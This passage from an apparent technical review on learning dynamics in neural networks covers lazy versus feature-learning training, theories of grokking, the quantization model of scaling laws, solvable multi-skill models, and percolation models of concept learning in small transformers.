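3. Run message passing with 2,000 weights at 1.245 examples per weight. The overlap should be about 0.48 after one round and settle near 0.69.
4. Integrate the seven Saad–Solla equations for two hidden units and train real networks with d = 100 and d = 1,000. The gap between theory and experiment should shrink as d grows.
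5. Solve the DMFT equations for linear regression, which need no random sampling, and compare them with the exact solution from the eigenvalues of the data matrix. Only then try a nonlinear loss.

Lucibello and Malatesta's notes are a good place to start with the replica method. Bonnaire and colleagues' lectures begin with random matrices and derive the dynamical equations in a few pages. Montanari and Urbani's appendices are useful for the programming, since they give the time grid and a test of it against 10,000 simulated runs of a network with four hidden units.

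A common error is to assume too much symmetry. For example, the replica-symmetric calculation gives an impossible storage capacity for the binary perceptron. In dynamics, the same error is to start all student units with exactly equal overlaps, because the Saad–Solla equations then keep them equal and the plateau never ends.

Taking limits in the wrong order is harder to notice. In the block of spins with m = tanh(Nh), letting h go to zero first gives m = 0, while letting N go to infinity first gives m = 1. DMFT takes the dimension to infinity with the training time held fixed, so it can't describe delays that grow with the dimension. For a target with information exponent 2, the initial overlap of 1/√d becomes zero in this limit, so the theory predicts that the network never learns. A real network escapes after a time proportional to ln(d). Montanari and Urbani avoid the problem by choosing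 a target with information exponent 1.

People also trust formulas outside the regime they were derived for. Bordelon and Pehlevan tested several approximations that take less computation on a linear network with five hidden layers. All agreed with the full theory near γ₀ = 0, but none matched the true loss curve at γ₀ = 1. Their theory assumes that the number of examples stays fixed while the width goes to infinity, and they warn that it may not hold when both grow together.

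## Kernel-like training, feature learning and delayed generalization

In Bordelon and Pehlevan's two-layer linear network, a slow fall in error gives way to a fast one only if the features change. Several theorists have generalized from such cases, proposing that learning is abrupt when a network passes from the lazy regime, where its features hardly move, to feature learning. They have mostly tested this idea on grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and generalizes much later.

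### Linearizing a network

A network's output f(w, x) depends on its weights w and the input x. As long as the weights stay close to their starting values w₀, a straight-line approximation describes the output well:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) lists how strongly each weight affects the output on x. These numbers act as a fixed set of features, and training only has to find a coefficient for each. The inner product of the gradients at two inputs is the neural tangent kernel (NTK):

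K(x, x′) = ∇f(w₀, x) · ∇f(w₀, x′)

The kernel K measures how far a gradient step on x′ moves the output on x. K stays practically constant throughout training in the lazy regime, but changes in the feature-learning, or rich, regime.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that the scale of the output can decide between the two. Take a model with a single weight, f = α(w² − 1), which starts at w = 1 with an output of 0 and has to reach an output of 1. If α = 1, the weight must grow to 1.41, which raises the slope of f by 41%. If α = 100, the weight only has to reach 1.005, and the slope changes by 0.5%. The second model fits its target before its features have moved. For squared error, Chizat and colleagues give a general criterion. Training is lazy if

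κ = (initial error) × (curvature of f) / (slope of f)²

is far below 1. In the one-weight model κ is 1/(2α), or 0.005 for α = 100.

Larger initial weights have the same effect if the initial output stays near zero. In a network with q layers of rectified linear units and no biases, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2^q, which is equivalent to multiplying α by 2^q. By the same criterion, a sum of m neurons becomes lazy as the width m grows if the sum is multiplied by 1/√m, but not if it is multiplied by 1/m.

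Lazy training makes a network easier to analyze but usually less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a wide version of a standard image classifier reached 89.7% test accuracy, while its linearized version reached 61.7%. Part of that gap comes from slow fitting, since the linearized network classified only 61.0% of its training images correctly.

### What a fixed kernel learns, and at what cost

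With squared error and small steps, the errors r on the training examples follow dr/dt = −K·r. Each eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors across the examples that shrinks without changing shape, at a rate set by its eigenvalue μⱼ:

rⱼ(t) = rⱼ(0) · e^(−μⱼt)

A pattern with μ = 1 halves every 0.7 time units, and one with μ = 0.01 halves every 69. The training loss is a sum of these exponentials with positive coefficients, so it always falls fastest at the start. A lazy network can be extremely slow, but its training loss can't stay on a plateau and then drop. (It can still look that way on a logarithmic time axis, which is common in plots of grokking.)

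A fixed kernel needs many examples because it has no preferred direction. In d dimensions there are about d^q/q! independent polynomials of degree q, and the initial kernel of a wide network gives nearly all of them the same small eigenvalue, of order d^(−q). Learning one of them therefore takes about d^q examples, even if the target depends on a single direction.

When a network can change its features, the number of examples it needs in one-pass training depends on the target's information exponent instead of its degree. In 100 dimensions, this number is on the order of 100 for z³ and 10,000 for z³ − 3z. A fixed kernel needs about a million examples for either. There is therefore often a range of dataset sizes in which a network can generalize only by changing its features.

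### Fitting first and learning features later

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, looked for grokking in this range. Their target is y = ½(β·x)², where β is a hidden direction. The network averages the responses φ(wᵢ·x) of N neurons and multiplies the result by α. The activation is φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h², so ε controls how much of the initial kernel goes to quadratic functions:

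K(x, x′) = x·x′ + ε²(x·x′)²

Linear functions have eigenvalue 1/d, and nearly all quadratic functions have eigenvalue 2ε²/d². With d = 100 and ε = 1, the lazy network learns linear patterns 50 times as fast as quadratic ones. The target has no linear part, but on a small training set some linear function will fit the labels fairly well by chance.

Kumar and colleagues used plain gradient descent. The training loss fell first, while the test loss rose. They split the test loss into parts for the overall size of the weights, poor alignment with β, and spurious linear functions. The linear part caused the early rise. After 1,000 to 2,000 passes over the data, the weights began to align with β and the test loss came down.

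Three kinds of change removed the delay:

- **A smaller output scale α.** The network then learned useful features from the start. Raising α made the delay longer, and a network with a huge α never generalized well.
- **A better initial kernel.** Raising ε did this, and so did adding a small part of the final solution to the initial weights. A low ε gave a longer delay but a lower final test loss, because the network had to learn better features.
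- **More data.** With 50 examples the network never generalized, with 120 it grokked, and with 500 the training and test losses fell together.

Changing α also created or removed grokking on handwritten digits and in a small transformer trained on modular addition. *Position* (2025) lists other ways to escape the lazy regime, such as scaling up the targets or scaling down the inputs. These interventions are good evidence that laziness can cause the delay. But the transformer grokked even though its loss departed from the linearized prediction early in training. Kumar and colleagues conclude that moving from lazy to rich training is sufficient for delayed generalization but not necessary.

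### What moves the features after the fit

A network that has fitted its training data almost perfectly has almost no gradient left, so something else has to keep changing the features. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, is one candidate. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, prove that it prevents a perfect fit. For a network with one hidden layer and no biases, as long as the kernel is roughly constant, the share of pattern j that remains as error is

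2λ / (μⱼ + 2λ)

where λ is the strength of weight decay in suitable units. With λ = 0.01, about 1% of a pattern with μ = 2 remains, but half of a pattern with μ = 0.02. The remaining errors are thus relatively largest in the patterns that the current features represent badly. They keep producing a gradient, which can strengthen the kernel for those patterns:

dμ/dt = 2λ · (a·y/(μ + 2λ) − μ)

Here y is the size of the pattern in the target, and a measures how strongly the remaining error raises μ. Since λ multiplies the whole expression, the delay in training steps should be proportional to 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate. Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 small networks on addition modulo 23 with different values of η and λ, and the delay followed this rule. The rule also held in a grid of 1,890 small transformers, although the derivation doesn't strictly apply to them. If weight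 decay is too strong, the kernel can't grow enough for the network to generalize, and if it is stronger still, the network can't fit its training data.

The derivation follows a single pattern and assumes that a is positive and roughly constant. μ grows fastest at the beginning and then slows down, with no sudden event. In this theory, the features take a long time to develop, and test accuracy jumps because of the scoring rule. A prediction changes only when the correct answer's score overtakes that of the best wrong answer, and many test examples reach that point at similar values of μ.

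### Delays with fixed features

The 1/(ηλ) rule can hold even when features don't change. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that grokking occurs in ridge regression, a linear method with fixed features and weight decay. If there are more weights than examples, the data constrain only some directions in weight space, and gradient descent quickly fits those. In all other directions, the random initial weights remain and spoil predictions on new inputs until weight decay removes them, at a rate of ηλ per step. With 100 examples, 1,000 weights, η = 1 and λ = 0.0001, their bound implies that the test error stays above 0.01 for at least about 12,000 steps, and halving λ doubles this minimum.

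Weight decay isn't essential either. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, solved a linear student that learns from a linear teacher and counts an answer as correct if its squared error is below a cutoff. Both losses decay smoothly, but the test loss is higher and crosses the cutoff later. If N is the number of examples and ρ = d/N, the delay for ρ below 1 is approximately

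ln(1/(1 − √ρ)) / (2η(1 − √ρ)²)

At ρ = 0.9 it is about 1,400 times as long as at ρ = 0.1. Nothing happens to the student when its loss crosses the cutoff, so Levi and colleagues call the jump in accuracy an artifact of the definition of accuracy. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) also found grokking in Gaussian processes, another method outside neural networks.

We therefore have to measure the features to show that feature learning causes a particular delay. Pracher and colleagues did this for a network that learned addition modulo 97. Its kernel developed wave-like patterns that match the structure of modular addition, and these kept strengthening between updates 3,000 and 20,000, long after training accuracy had levelled off. No rigorous proof yet covers the whole sequence, from an early lazy fit through a long period of poor generalization to success by feature learning. Xu and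 colleagues list this as an open problem.

### A first-order transition in single neurons

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) studies networks trained with noise and weight decay until they reach equilibrium, so training time does not enter the calculation. Instead, the paper varies the number of examples n, the noise level σ² or the width N. In its main example, the target is z − 0.3(z³ − 3z), where z is the component of the input along a hidden direction w*.

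The order parameter is the overlap Φ = w·w* of one neuron with that direction. Its probability is proportional to exp(−d·S(Φ)), so in high dimensions nearly all neurons sit at the lowest points of the function S. The control parameter is a combination of the settings:

u = n²σ_a² / (σ⁴dN)

where σ_a² sets the size of the output weights. Below u ≈ 30.2, the only lowest point is at Φ = 0. At that value, two more near Φ = +1 and Φ = −1 become equally low, and some neurons move there.

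The neurons don't all align with w* at once, because each one that does reduces the remaining error and so weakens the pull on the others. Rubin and colleagues compare this to compressing water vapor, where each droplet that forms relieves some of the pressure. For a range of u, aligned and unaligned neurons coexist in a mixed phase, until enough data or low enough noise aligns them all.

The overlap of a single neuron therefore jumps from about 0 to about 1, while the error of the whole network changes gradually across the mixed phase. In a second example, addition modulo 401, the calculated error falls by 30% as σ² decreases from 0.227 to 0.175. A benchmark score would change slope at each end of this interval, even though the transition is first-order at the level of neurons.

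Simulations support the theory for the cubic target. Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks at each of several sizes, and the onset of cubic learning around σ² = 0.18 became sharper as the system grew, as expected at a phase transition. In 150 dimensions, the networks learned part of the cubic term from 3,000 examples, whereas a fixed kernel would need about 500,000. The linear term helped the networks find w*, as in the staircase targets.

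However, the features already adapt gradually to the target below the critical u, so this is not quite a transition out of the lazy regime. The calculation also replaces sums over the training examples with averages over all inputs, which removes the difference between training and test error. It therefore explains how features can form suddenly, but not why test performance lags behind training performance.

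Researchers still dispute whether grokking in general is a first-order transition. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) points out that a delay followed by a sharp change is compatible with more than one kind of transition, and cites work that attributes grokking to slow, glass-like relaxation without any transition. It proposes comparing networks of several sizes and ruling out a smooth crossover before determining the order of the transition.

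### Weight norm and competing circuits

Other explanations focus on the weight norm, the overall size of the weights. As Kumar and colleagues recount, Ziming Liu and colleagues found in 2022 that large initial weights induce grokking, and concluded that the solutions that generalize have smaller weights. Vikrant Varma and colleagues proposed in 2023 that two circuits compete, one that forms quickly and memorizes the training data and another that forms slowly and generalizes. The generalizing circuit needs smaller weights to reach the same loss, so weight decay eventually favors it.

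Kumar and colleagues give a counterexample to both. A two-layer network trained on addition modulo 23 without weight decay grokked while its weight norm increased. They argue that large initial weights cause grokking by making the network lazy. On handwritten digits, they removed the delay by changing only α, with the initial weights held fixed. Howe's *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) likewise reports interventions that separate the time of generalization from the weight norm. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal role of the norm as unresolved.

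These results count against a small norm as the universal cause, but weight decay can still matter in networks that use it. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), the weights first converge quickly to the lazy solution, then drift slowly toward a smaller norm while still fitting the data. Weight decay can start or speed up this drift. The competing-circuits account also fits the lazy-to-rich account fairly well. The memorizing circuit would correspond to the lazy fit, and the generalizing circuit to the features that form later. The two accounts differ in how they explain why the generalizing circuit replaces the memorizing one.

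### Why fresh data are different

Grokking requires a gap between training and test performance, and so it requires repeated data. If every example is new, the loss on it just before the update is an unbiased estimate of the test loss. The two curves coincide apart from noise, and the network can't fit its data early and generalize late. Most emergent abilities of language models appear in pretraining, where the model sees much of its text only once, so a jump there is usually closer to a loss plateau than to grokking. (Xu and colleagues do cite several reports of grokking in large language models.)

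Abrupt learning on fresh data doesn't need a lazy phase. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies one-pass training on a target with many perpendicular hidden directions. The student starts with tiny weights, the opposite of the lazy setting. Each direction has its own plateau, and the time to leave it follows the formula for a single hidden direction with an information exponent above 2, divided by the strength of that direction's contribution to the target.

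The features of the student's neurons change from the first training step. The delay before the loss drops comes from feedback between a neuron's overlap and the rate at which that overlap grows, which a fixed kernel lacks. With squared error, a training-loss plateau that ends in a fast drop therefore requires features to change, but it can occur in a network that was never in the lazy, kernel-like regime.

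## Many sudden skills and one smooth loss curve

A single hidden direction can produce a plateau and then a sudden drop in the loss, yet a language model's pretraining loss falls along a smooth power law. These are consistent if the model learns many skills, each suddenly but at a different time, and no single skill accounts for much of the total loss.

### The quantization model

The best-known version of this idea comes from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They make three assumptions:

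1. What a model has to learn breaks up into discrete skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it.
2. Some quanta lower the loss more than others, and models learn the most useful ones first.
3. The frequencies with which text calls for the quanta follow a power law. The k-th most common quantum matters for a share p_k of all tokens, with p_k proportional to k^−(α+1).

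Suppose that each token depends on only one quantum, and that learning it lowers the loss on those tokens from b to a. Once a model has learned the first n quanta, its remaining excess loss is

L_n − a = (b − a) · (p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …) ∝ n^−α

The model learns each quantum in a single step, but its excess loss falls as a power law in the number of quanta learned. With α = 0.4, learning ten times as many quanta removes 60% of the excess loss. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the excess loss falls as the same power of model size.

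Michaud and colleagues built a task called multitask sparse parity to test this. Each input starts with control bits, exactly one of which is on to indicate the subtask. The other bits are random, and the label is the parity of three of them, with a different three for each subtask. With 500 subtasks and α = 0.4, the rarest subtask appears about 6,000 times less often than the most common one. Networks with one hidden layer learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss across subtasks fell smoothly.

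### Two parameters per skill

The quantization model assumes that skills arrive suddenly, without deriving this from training. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derive it for multitask sparse parity. Let g_k be the function that returns the correct parity (+1 or −1) on inputs from subtask k and 0 on all other inputs. The model's output is

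f = a₁b₁g₁ + a₂b₂g₂ + … + a_N b_N g_N

Training adjusts only a_k and b_k. The target on subtask k is S·g_k, so the model has learned skill k when the skill strength R_k = a_k b_k reaches S. R_k is the order parameter. Subtask i has frequency p_i proportional to i^−(α+1).

No two of the functions g_k are nonzero on the same input, so the squared error splits into a separate term for each skill, p_k(S − R_k)²/2. Gradient descent with learning rate η then gives

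da_k/dt = η p_k b_k (S − R_k)

db_k/dt = η p_k a_k (S − R_k)

If a_k and b_k start out equal and positive, they stay equal, and their product follows

dR_k/dt = 2η p_k R_k (S − R_k)

R_k/S = 1 / (1 + (S/R_k(0) − 1) · e^(−2η p_k S t))

This is a sigmoid (S-shaped) curve. It rises slowly at first because each parameter's gradient is proportional to the other parameter, and both start small. With one parameter per skill, as in a method with fixed features, the equation would be dR_k/dt = η p_k (S − R_k), and the strength would rise fastest at the start.

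The strength reaches half its final value at time

t_k = ln(S/R_k(0) − 1) / (2η p_k S)

If all skills start at the same strength, t_k is proportional to 1/p_k, and so to k^(α+1). For α = 0.6, the fifth skill takes 5^1.6 ≈ 13 times as long to appear as the first.

### Exponents for time, data, parameters and compute

Once the model has learned n skills, the remaining loss is proportional to n^−α, as in the quantization model. The exponent for each resource depends on how many skills the model can learn with a given amount of that resource.

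- **Time.** By time T, the model has learned the skills with k^(α+1) below some multiple of T, so n grows as T^(1/(α+1)). The loss falls as T^(−α/(α+1)).
- **Data.** A training set of D examples contains about D·p_k examples of skill k. One example is enough for this model, because it already has the function g_k. Skills with D·p_k well below 1 are probably missing from the data, so n grows as D^(1/(α+1)) and the exponent is the same as for time.
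- **Parameters.** A model with room for only the N most common skill functions leaves a loss proportional to N^−α.
- **Compute.** Nam and colleagues define compute as C = N × T. It's wasteful to train for longer than the N-th skill needs, or to include skills that training won't reach. The best balance is T ∝ N^(α+1), which makes C proportional to N^(α+2) and the loss proportional to C^(−α/(α+2)).

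For α = 0.6 these come to:

| Resource | Loss exponent | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.375 | 6.3 times |
| Data | 0.375 | 6.3 times |
| Parameters | 0.6 | 3.2 times |
| Compute | 0.23 | 20 times |

Each row except the last assumes that the other resources are plentiful.

The smooth look of the total loss also follows from the same arithmetic. Learning skill k removes about α/k of the remaining loss, and skill k + 1 follows after a further (α + 1)/k of the time elapsed so far. With α = 0.6, the hundredth skill removes 0.6% of the remaining loss, and the next skill follows after a further 1.6% of the elapsed time. The first few skills remove larger shares, so they are still visible as steps.

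When α is small, the power law holds only with a very large number of skills. With α = 0.1, the skills beyond the 50,000th would account for about a third of the total loss, and a simulation with only 50,000 skills visibly deviated from the predicted line. The parameter exponents measured for language models are also around 0.1.

### From one skill to five

An ordinary network doesn't have the functions g_k and must find the relevant bits itself. To allow for this, Nam and colleagues added one constant for each resource and fitted it on a two-layer network that learned a single skill. With the fitted constants, skills grow more slowly over time by a factor of 22, and each skill needs 800 examples and 4 hidden units.

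They then trained networks on five skills with α = 0.6, where each skill was the parity of 3 bits out of 32. Without further fitting, the model predicted fairly well when each skill would appear as training time, data or width increased. For example, it predicts that the network needs about 1,350 training examples in all to learn the first skill and 17,700 to learn the fifth, because only 4.5% of the examples belong to the fifth.

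The model predicted the positions of the skill curves more accurately than their shapes. During training, real skills took longer than predicted to approach full strength, because several neurons contribute to each skill and some of them are slow. As data increased, skills appeared more abruptly than predicted. The results for width varied a lot between runs because a network sometimes used its few neurons for a rare skill instead of a common one. In a small transformer trained with α = 0.9, the time at which a skill reached 5% strength grew as k^1.9, as predicted.

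A single constant can work for all five skills because they are equally hard. Each is a 3-bit parity, so they differ only in frequency, which the experimenters know. If skills also differed in difficulty, a model could learn a rare easy one before a common hard one. Even on multitask sparse parity, the data alone don't determine the exponents. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that they also depend on the settings of the optimizer Adam, and that no setting gave exactly the expected relation between the exponents and the skill frequencies.

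The skills are also independent of one another, which *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) calls one of the main limitations of the task. The paper introduces a version in which some subtasks build on others. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) feeds the results of small parities into a tree of logic gates, where moving a parity to another level generally changes the answer. In these tasks, a skill's frequency no longer determines when a network can learn it, because the network may have to learn other skills first.

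### Sharp transitions in a network that finds its own skills

Nam and colleagues built the skills into their model. In the two-layer networks that Ren and colleagues studied, training has to discover the skills, which are perpendicular hidden directions in the target. Direction p has strength a_p, and their theorem gives a time T_p for each direction that the network is wide enough to learn. The neuron that will learn direction p has almost no overlap with it until just before T_p, and an overlap close to 1 just after. As the input dimension d grows, the time this jump takes shrinks to a vanishing share of T_p.

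If a_p is proportional to p^−β, with β above 1/2, the network learns direction p at a time proportional to p^β, and this lowers the squared error by an amount proportional to p^−2β. Adding up the directions still to come gives

loss ∝ T^(−(2β−1)/β)

For β = 0.8, the exponent is 0.75, and the fifth direction takes 3.6 times as long to learn as the first. A network with m neurons can learn roughly m directions, so the exponent for width is 2β − 1 = 0.6. The exponent for compute is (2β − 1)/(1 + β), or 1/3. Ren and colleagues simulated gradient descent on 1,024 directions in 2,048 dimensions, and the loss fell with compute at close to this rate, though slightly more steeply because the number of directions was finite.

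Several assumptions keep the directions from interfering with each other:

- The inputs are Gaussian and the directions perpendicular, so the directions' contributions to the target are uncorrelated.
- The activation function is even and has an information exponent above 2. Overlaps then grow faster than exponentially, and a neuron with a small head start on one direction aligns with it before its other overlaps have grown much.
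- The initial weights are tiny, so the neurons hardly affect one another at first.
- Each neuron's output weight is tied to the length of its input weights. The neuron contributes almost nothing until it has found its direction. Its output then grows quickly and removes that direction from the remaining error, which leaves the other directions to other neurons.
- The number of directions is at most a small power of d, every example is new, and the learning rate is very small.

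The proof of sharp transitions doesn't assume that the strengths follow a power law, but the smooth total depends on that assumption. The exponent of 0.75 holds along a single run with a fixed learning rate. If one instead chooses the learning rate to suit each training budget, the exponent for the number of examples is half as large.

Both results follow the same rule. If skill k removes an amount of loss proportional to k^−u and arrives at a time proportional to k^v, the loss falls as T^(−(u−1)/v). Nam and colleagues have u = v = α + 1, while Ren and colleagues have u = 2β and v = β. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives this rule from an approximation that covers perceptrons, convolutional networks and attention layers when their weights are close to zero. The loss followed the predicted power law in a network that received waves of different frequencies as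 inputs, but a standard network that received the raw input showed no power law on the same target. Sudden skills therefore add up to a power law only if their sizes and arrival times are suitably distributed.

### Looking for quanta in language models

Nobody has a list of the skills that language modeling requires. Michaud and colleagues looked for such skills in Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes trained on the same text. Average loss fell as a power law in model size with an exponent of 0.083, so the frequency of the k-th most common quantum should fall as k^−1.083. To estimate the frequencies, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those with similar gradients. Many groups matched a recognizable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The group sizes fell as about k^−1.24.

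Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty in that exponent at 0.2 or more, so they consider the result compatible with the prediction. The measured α is 0.24 and the expected α is 0.083, but this is a weak test because an error of 0.2 either way would allow any α from 0.04 to 0.44.

The losses on single tokens give mixed evidence. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular model size. For most, it dropped at several sizes, and Michaud and colleagues suggest that these tokens depend on several quanta. That explanation is hard to refute, because enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve. They acknowledge that treating the learning as smooth at every level might be simpler, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one training run at each size.

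Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, divided the loss more finely. They trained a 9-million-parameter transformer to add three-digit numbers and calculated how much of the change in each output token's loss came from movement along particular directions in weight space. They then grouped tokens with similar curves. For one direction, they found a group in which 90% of the tokens required carrying a digit. This skill didn't show up when they grouped tokens by their ordinary loss. In 35.5% of the groups, the fastest acceleration came after step 1,000, when the average loss had already flattened, but this happened in none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves.

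This is direct evidence that an average can hide sudden changes, but only along chosen directions. In a second model, trained on English Wikipedia, some groups moved opposite ways along the same direction. A sharp change along one direction therefore doesn't always mean the model gained a skill, and movement along other directions can offset it.

### Real and apparent sharpness

In the multilinear model of Nam and colleagues, one can calculate how much of a jump comes from learning and how much from scoring. Let sharpness be the time a curve takes to rise from 10% to 90%, divided by the time it takes to reach 50%. Smaller values mean a more sudden rise. For skill strength, the ratio is

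2 ln 9 / ln(S/R_k(0) − 1)

If the initial strength is 1% of the target, the ratio of the skill's rise time to the time it takes to reach the halfway point is 0.96. If the initial strength is one millionth of the target, the ratio is 0.32. The skill's frequency and the learning rate cancel out of this ratio. The curve is smooth for any positive initial strength, and it becomes a true jump only in the limit where the initial strength goes to zero and time is measured in units of t_k.

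Now add an all-or-nothing score. A test has five items that all need the same skill, the network solves each one with probability R_k/S, and it gets credit only if all five are right. By the exact-match formula, the expected score is (R_k/S)^5. (The link between strength and success is an extra assumption. If one scored only the sign of the output, this model would be right from the start, because even a weak skill gives the correct sign.)

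| Type of skill | Sharpness of strength | Sharpness of five-item score |
|---|---|---|
| One parameter, starting from zero | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Two parameters, initial strength 1% | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Two parameters, initial strength one millionth | 0.32 | 0.21 |

Scoring makes every rise look more sudden. It even gives the one-parameter skill an S-shaped curve with a flat start, although that skill improves fastest at the beginning. The effect is limited in this example, because a one-parameter skill's score would look as sudden as the strength in the last row only if the test had about 11,000 items and all of them had to be answered correctly. But someone who saw only a score with a sharpness of 0.5 couldn't tell whether it came from a moderately sudden skill and a strict test or from a more sudden skill and a lenient test.

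The next table follows the tenth skill in a model with unlimited skills, α = 0.6 and initial strengths of one millionth. Time is in units of t₁₀, the time the skill takes to reach half strength, and losses are percentages of their initial values.

| Time | Total loss | Loss on tenth skill | Five-item score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 21.5% | 99% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 19.3% | 88% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 17.8% | 25% | 3% |
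| 1.2 | 16.6% | 0.4% | 74% |
| 1.4 | 15.7% | 0.002% | 98% |

The loss on the tenth skill falls sharply between 0.8 and 1.2, and the score jumps slightly later. The total loss falls steadily throughout, since the tenth skill accounts for only 1.1% of it at the start and the model learns neighboring skills at around the same time.

The total loss would follow the same power law even if every skill were gradual. The derivation of the time exponent requires only that all skills share a learning curve, stretched in time by a factor of k^(α+1), and that each skill's loss eventually falls fast enough. One-parameter skills, which are gradual, meet both conditions and give the same exponent of 0.375. Skills can therefore be sudden even when the total loss is smooth, though a sudden jump in a score doesn't prove that they are.

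A measured power law is thus weak evidence for quanta. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists several other proposed sources of scaling exponents, including the dimension of the data and the way networks pack many features into few neurons. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks instead of assuming it, but concludes that networks learn them gradually and in parallel. Skills can also overlap somewhat in the multilinear model. With the settings in the last table, the first five skills rise one after another, but the sixth starts rising before the fifth has finished.

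Separating these cases requires measuring the strength or loss of a single skill on a continuous scale. This is easy in multitask sparse parity, where the experimenter defines the skills. For language models, *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that researchers can identify quanta only after training, and that these quanta often don't correspond to interpretable skills.

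## Percolation models of concept learning

Concepts in language overlap, unlike the skills in multitask sparse parity. A reader who learns that a lawyer is a person can infer that lawyers sleep without having read about a sleeping lawyer. Percolation theory, the branch of statistical physics that studies how scattered links join into large clusters, can model when such inferences become possible. Lubana and colleagues tested this idea on a small transformer trained on an artificial language.

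### How links support inferences

Draw a graph with entities on one side and properties on the other, and add a link whenever an entity and a property appear together in a sentence. With four entities and four properties there are 16 possible pairs. Suppose the text has shown six of them:

| | walks | stoic | tall | laughs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | seen | inferred | | |
| lawyer | seen | seen | | |
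| nurse | | | seen | inferred |
| guard | | | seen | seen |

"Man" and "stoic" have never appeared together, but a chain of three links joins them, from "man" to "walks" to "lawyer" to "stoic". Men and lawyers share a property, so what applies to one may well apply to the other. A similar chain joins "nurse" to "laughs". No chain joins "man" to "tall", because the graph has two separate clusters. If the next sentence mentions a tall man, that one extra link merges the clusters, so chains join all 16 pairs and the number of inferred pairs rises from two to nine.

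In a larger graph with |E| entities and |K| properties, let each possible link be present with probability p. A property then leads to about p|E| further entities, and each of those leads to about p|K| further properties. Each round trip multiplies the number of properties reached by p²|E||K|. If this factor is below 1, chains die out and every cluster stays small. If it is above 1, a chain can spread through a finite share of the graph. The percolation threshold is therefore

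p_c = 1/√(|E||K|)

There are |E||K| possible links, so about √(|E||K|) of them are present at the threshold. Above it, the largest cluster contains a share x of the entities and a share y of the properties, where

x = 1 − exp(−p|K|y) and y = 1 − exp(−p|E|x)

In the main experiment, each class has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, so 162,000 links are possible. The threshold is at about 402 links, or 0.25% of that total.

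| Links present | Entities in largest cluster | Properties in largest cluster | Pairs it joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 402 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 443 | 28% | 7% | 2% |
| 604 | 79% | 23% | 18% |
| 805 | 96% | 35% | 33% |
| 1,207 | 99.9% | 49% | 49% |

At twice the threshold, the text has shown 0.5% of the pairs, and chains join 33%. (These figures ignore the rounding that occurs in a graph of finite size.)

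Just above the threshold, x and y grow in proportion to p − p_c, so the transition is continuous. The share of joined pairs is x times y, which grows as (p − p_c)², so its slope is also continuous at the threshold.

### Three phases of learning

The language in the main experiment has 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided evenly among 10 classes that share no entities or properties. Each entity appears with a random 15% of its class's properties. A grammar generates the sentences, with descriptive constraints on which descriptions fit an entity and relational constraints on which subjects and objects fit a verb. The data does not include class labels.

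Lubana and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer for up to 100,000 steps, on 128 new sentences per step. In 80% of the data, the model had to produce any valid sentence (free generation). In another 10%, it had to put shuffled words in order (unscrambling), and in the last 10%, it had to produce a sentence containing given words (conditional generation).

Training went through three phases:

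1. **Grammar.** Around step 100, the model began to produce grammatical sentences. In unscrambling, the share of words in the right place started to rise at the same time.
2. **Relational constraints.** Around step 1,000, accuracy on these went from almost zero to almost perfect. Unscrambling and conditional generation improved suddenly soon afterwards, mainly on sentences that don't depend on descriptions. Descriptive accuracy stayed slightly above 10%, which is chance level with 10 classes.
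3. **Descriptive constraints.** Around step 10,000, descriptive accuracy began to climb roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, and it reached 30–35%. The other two tasks followed after a short delay.

Losses on individual tasks also fell at these points, and partial-credit scores turned upward, so all-or-nothing scoring can't be the whole explanation.

Lubana and colleagues argue that the model was inferring pairs it had never seen, and they support this by estimating what memorization alone could achieve. If the model must see a pair four times to remember it, it should reach about 15% by step 10,000. This estimate assumes that the tested pairs are drawn at random from a class, but in free generation the model generates its own pairs and could score higher by repeating the ones it remembers. A comparison of likelihoods is more convincing. The model assigned almost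 the same likelihood to sentences with randomly chosen valid pairs, most of them absent from the training data, as to sentences with training pairs. Sentences that broke the constraints became much less likely.

### Testing the square root

If each training step adds links at a steady rate, the model should reach the threshold after a number of steps proportional to √(|E||K|). Lubana and colleagues kept the number of entities fixed and varied the number of properties from 14,800 to 38,800, which should delay the transition by a factor of 1.6. When they divided the number of steps by √|K|, the curves for descriptive accuracy turned upward at about the same point. As expected, |K| didn't affect when the model learned grammar and relational constraints.

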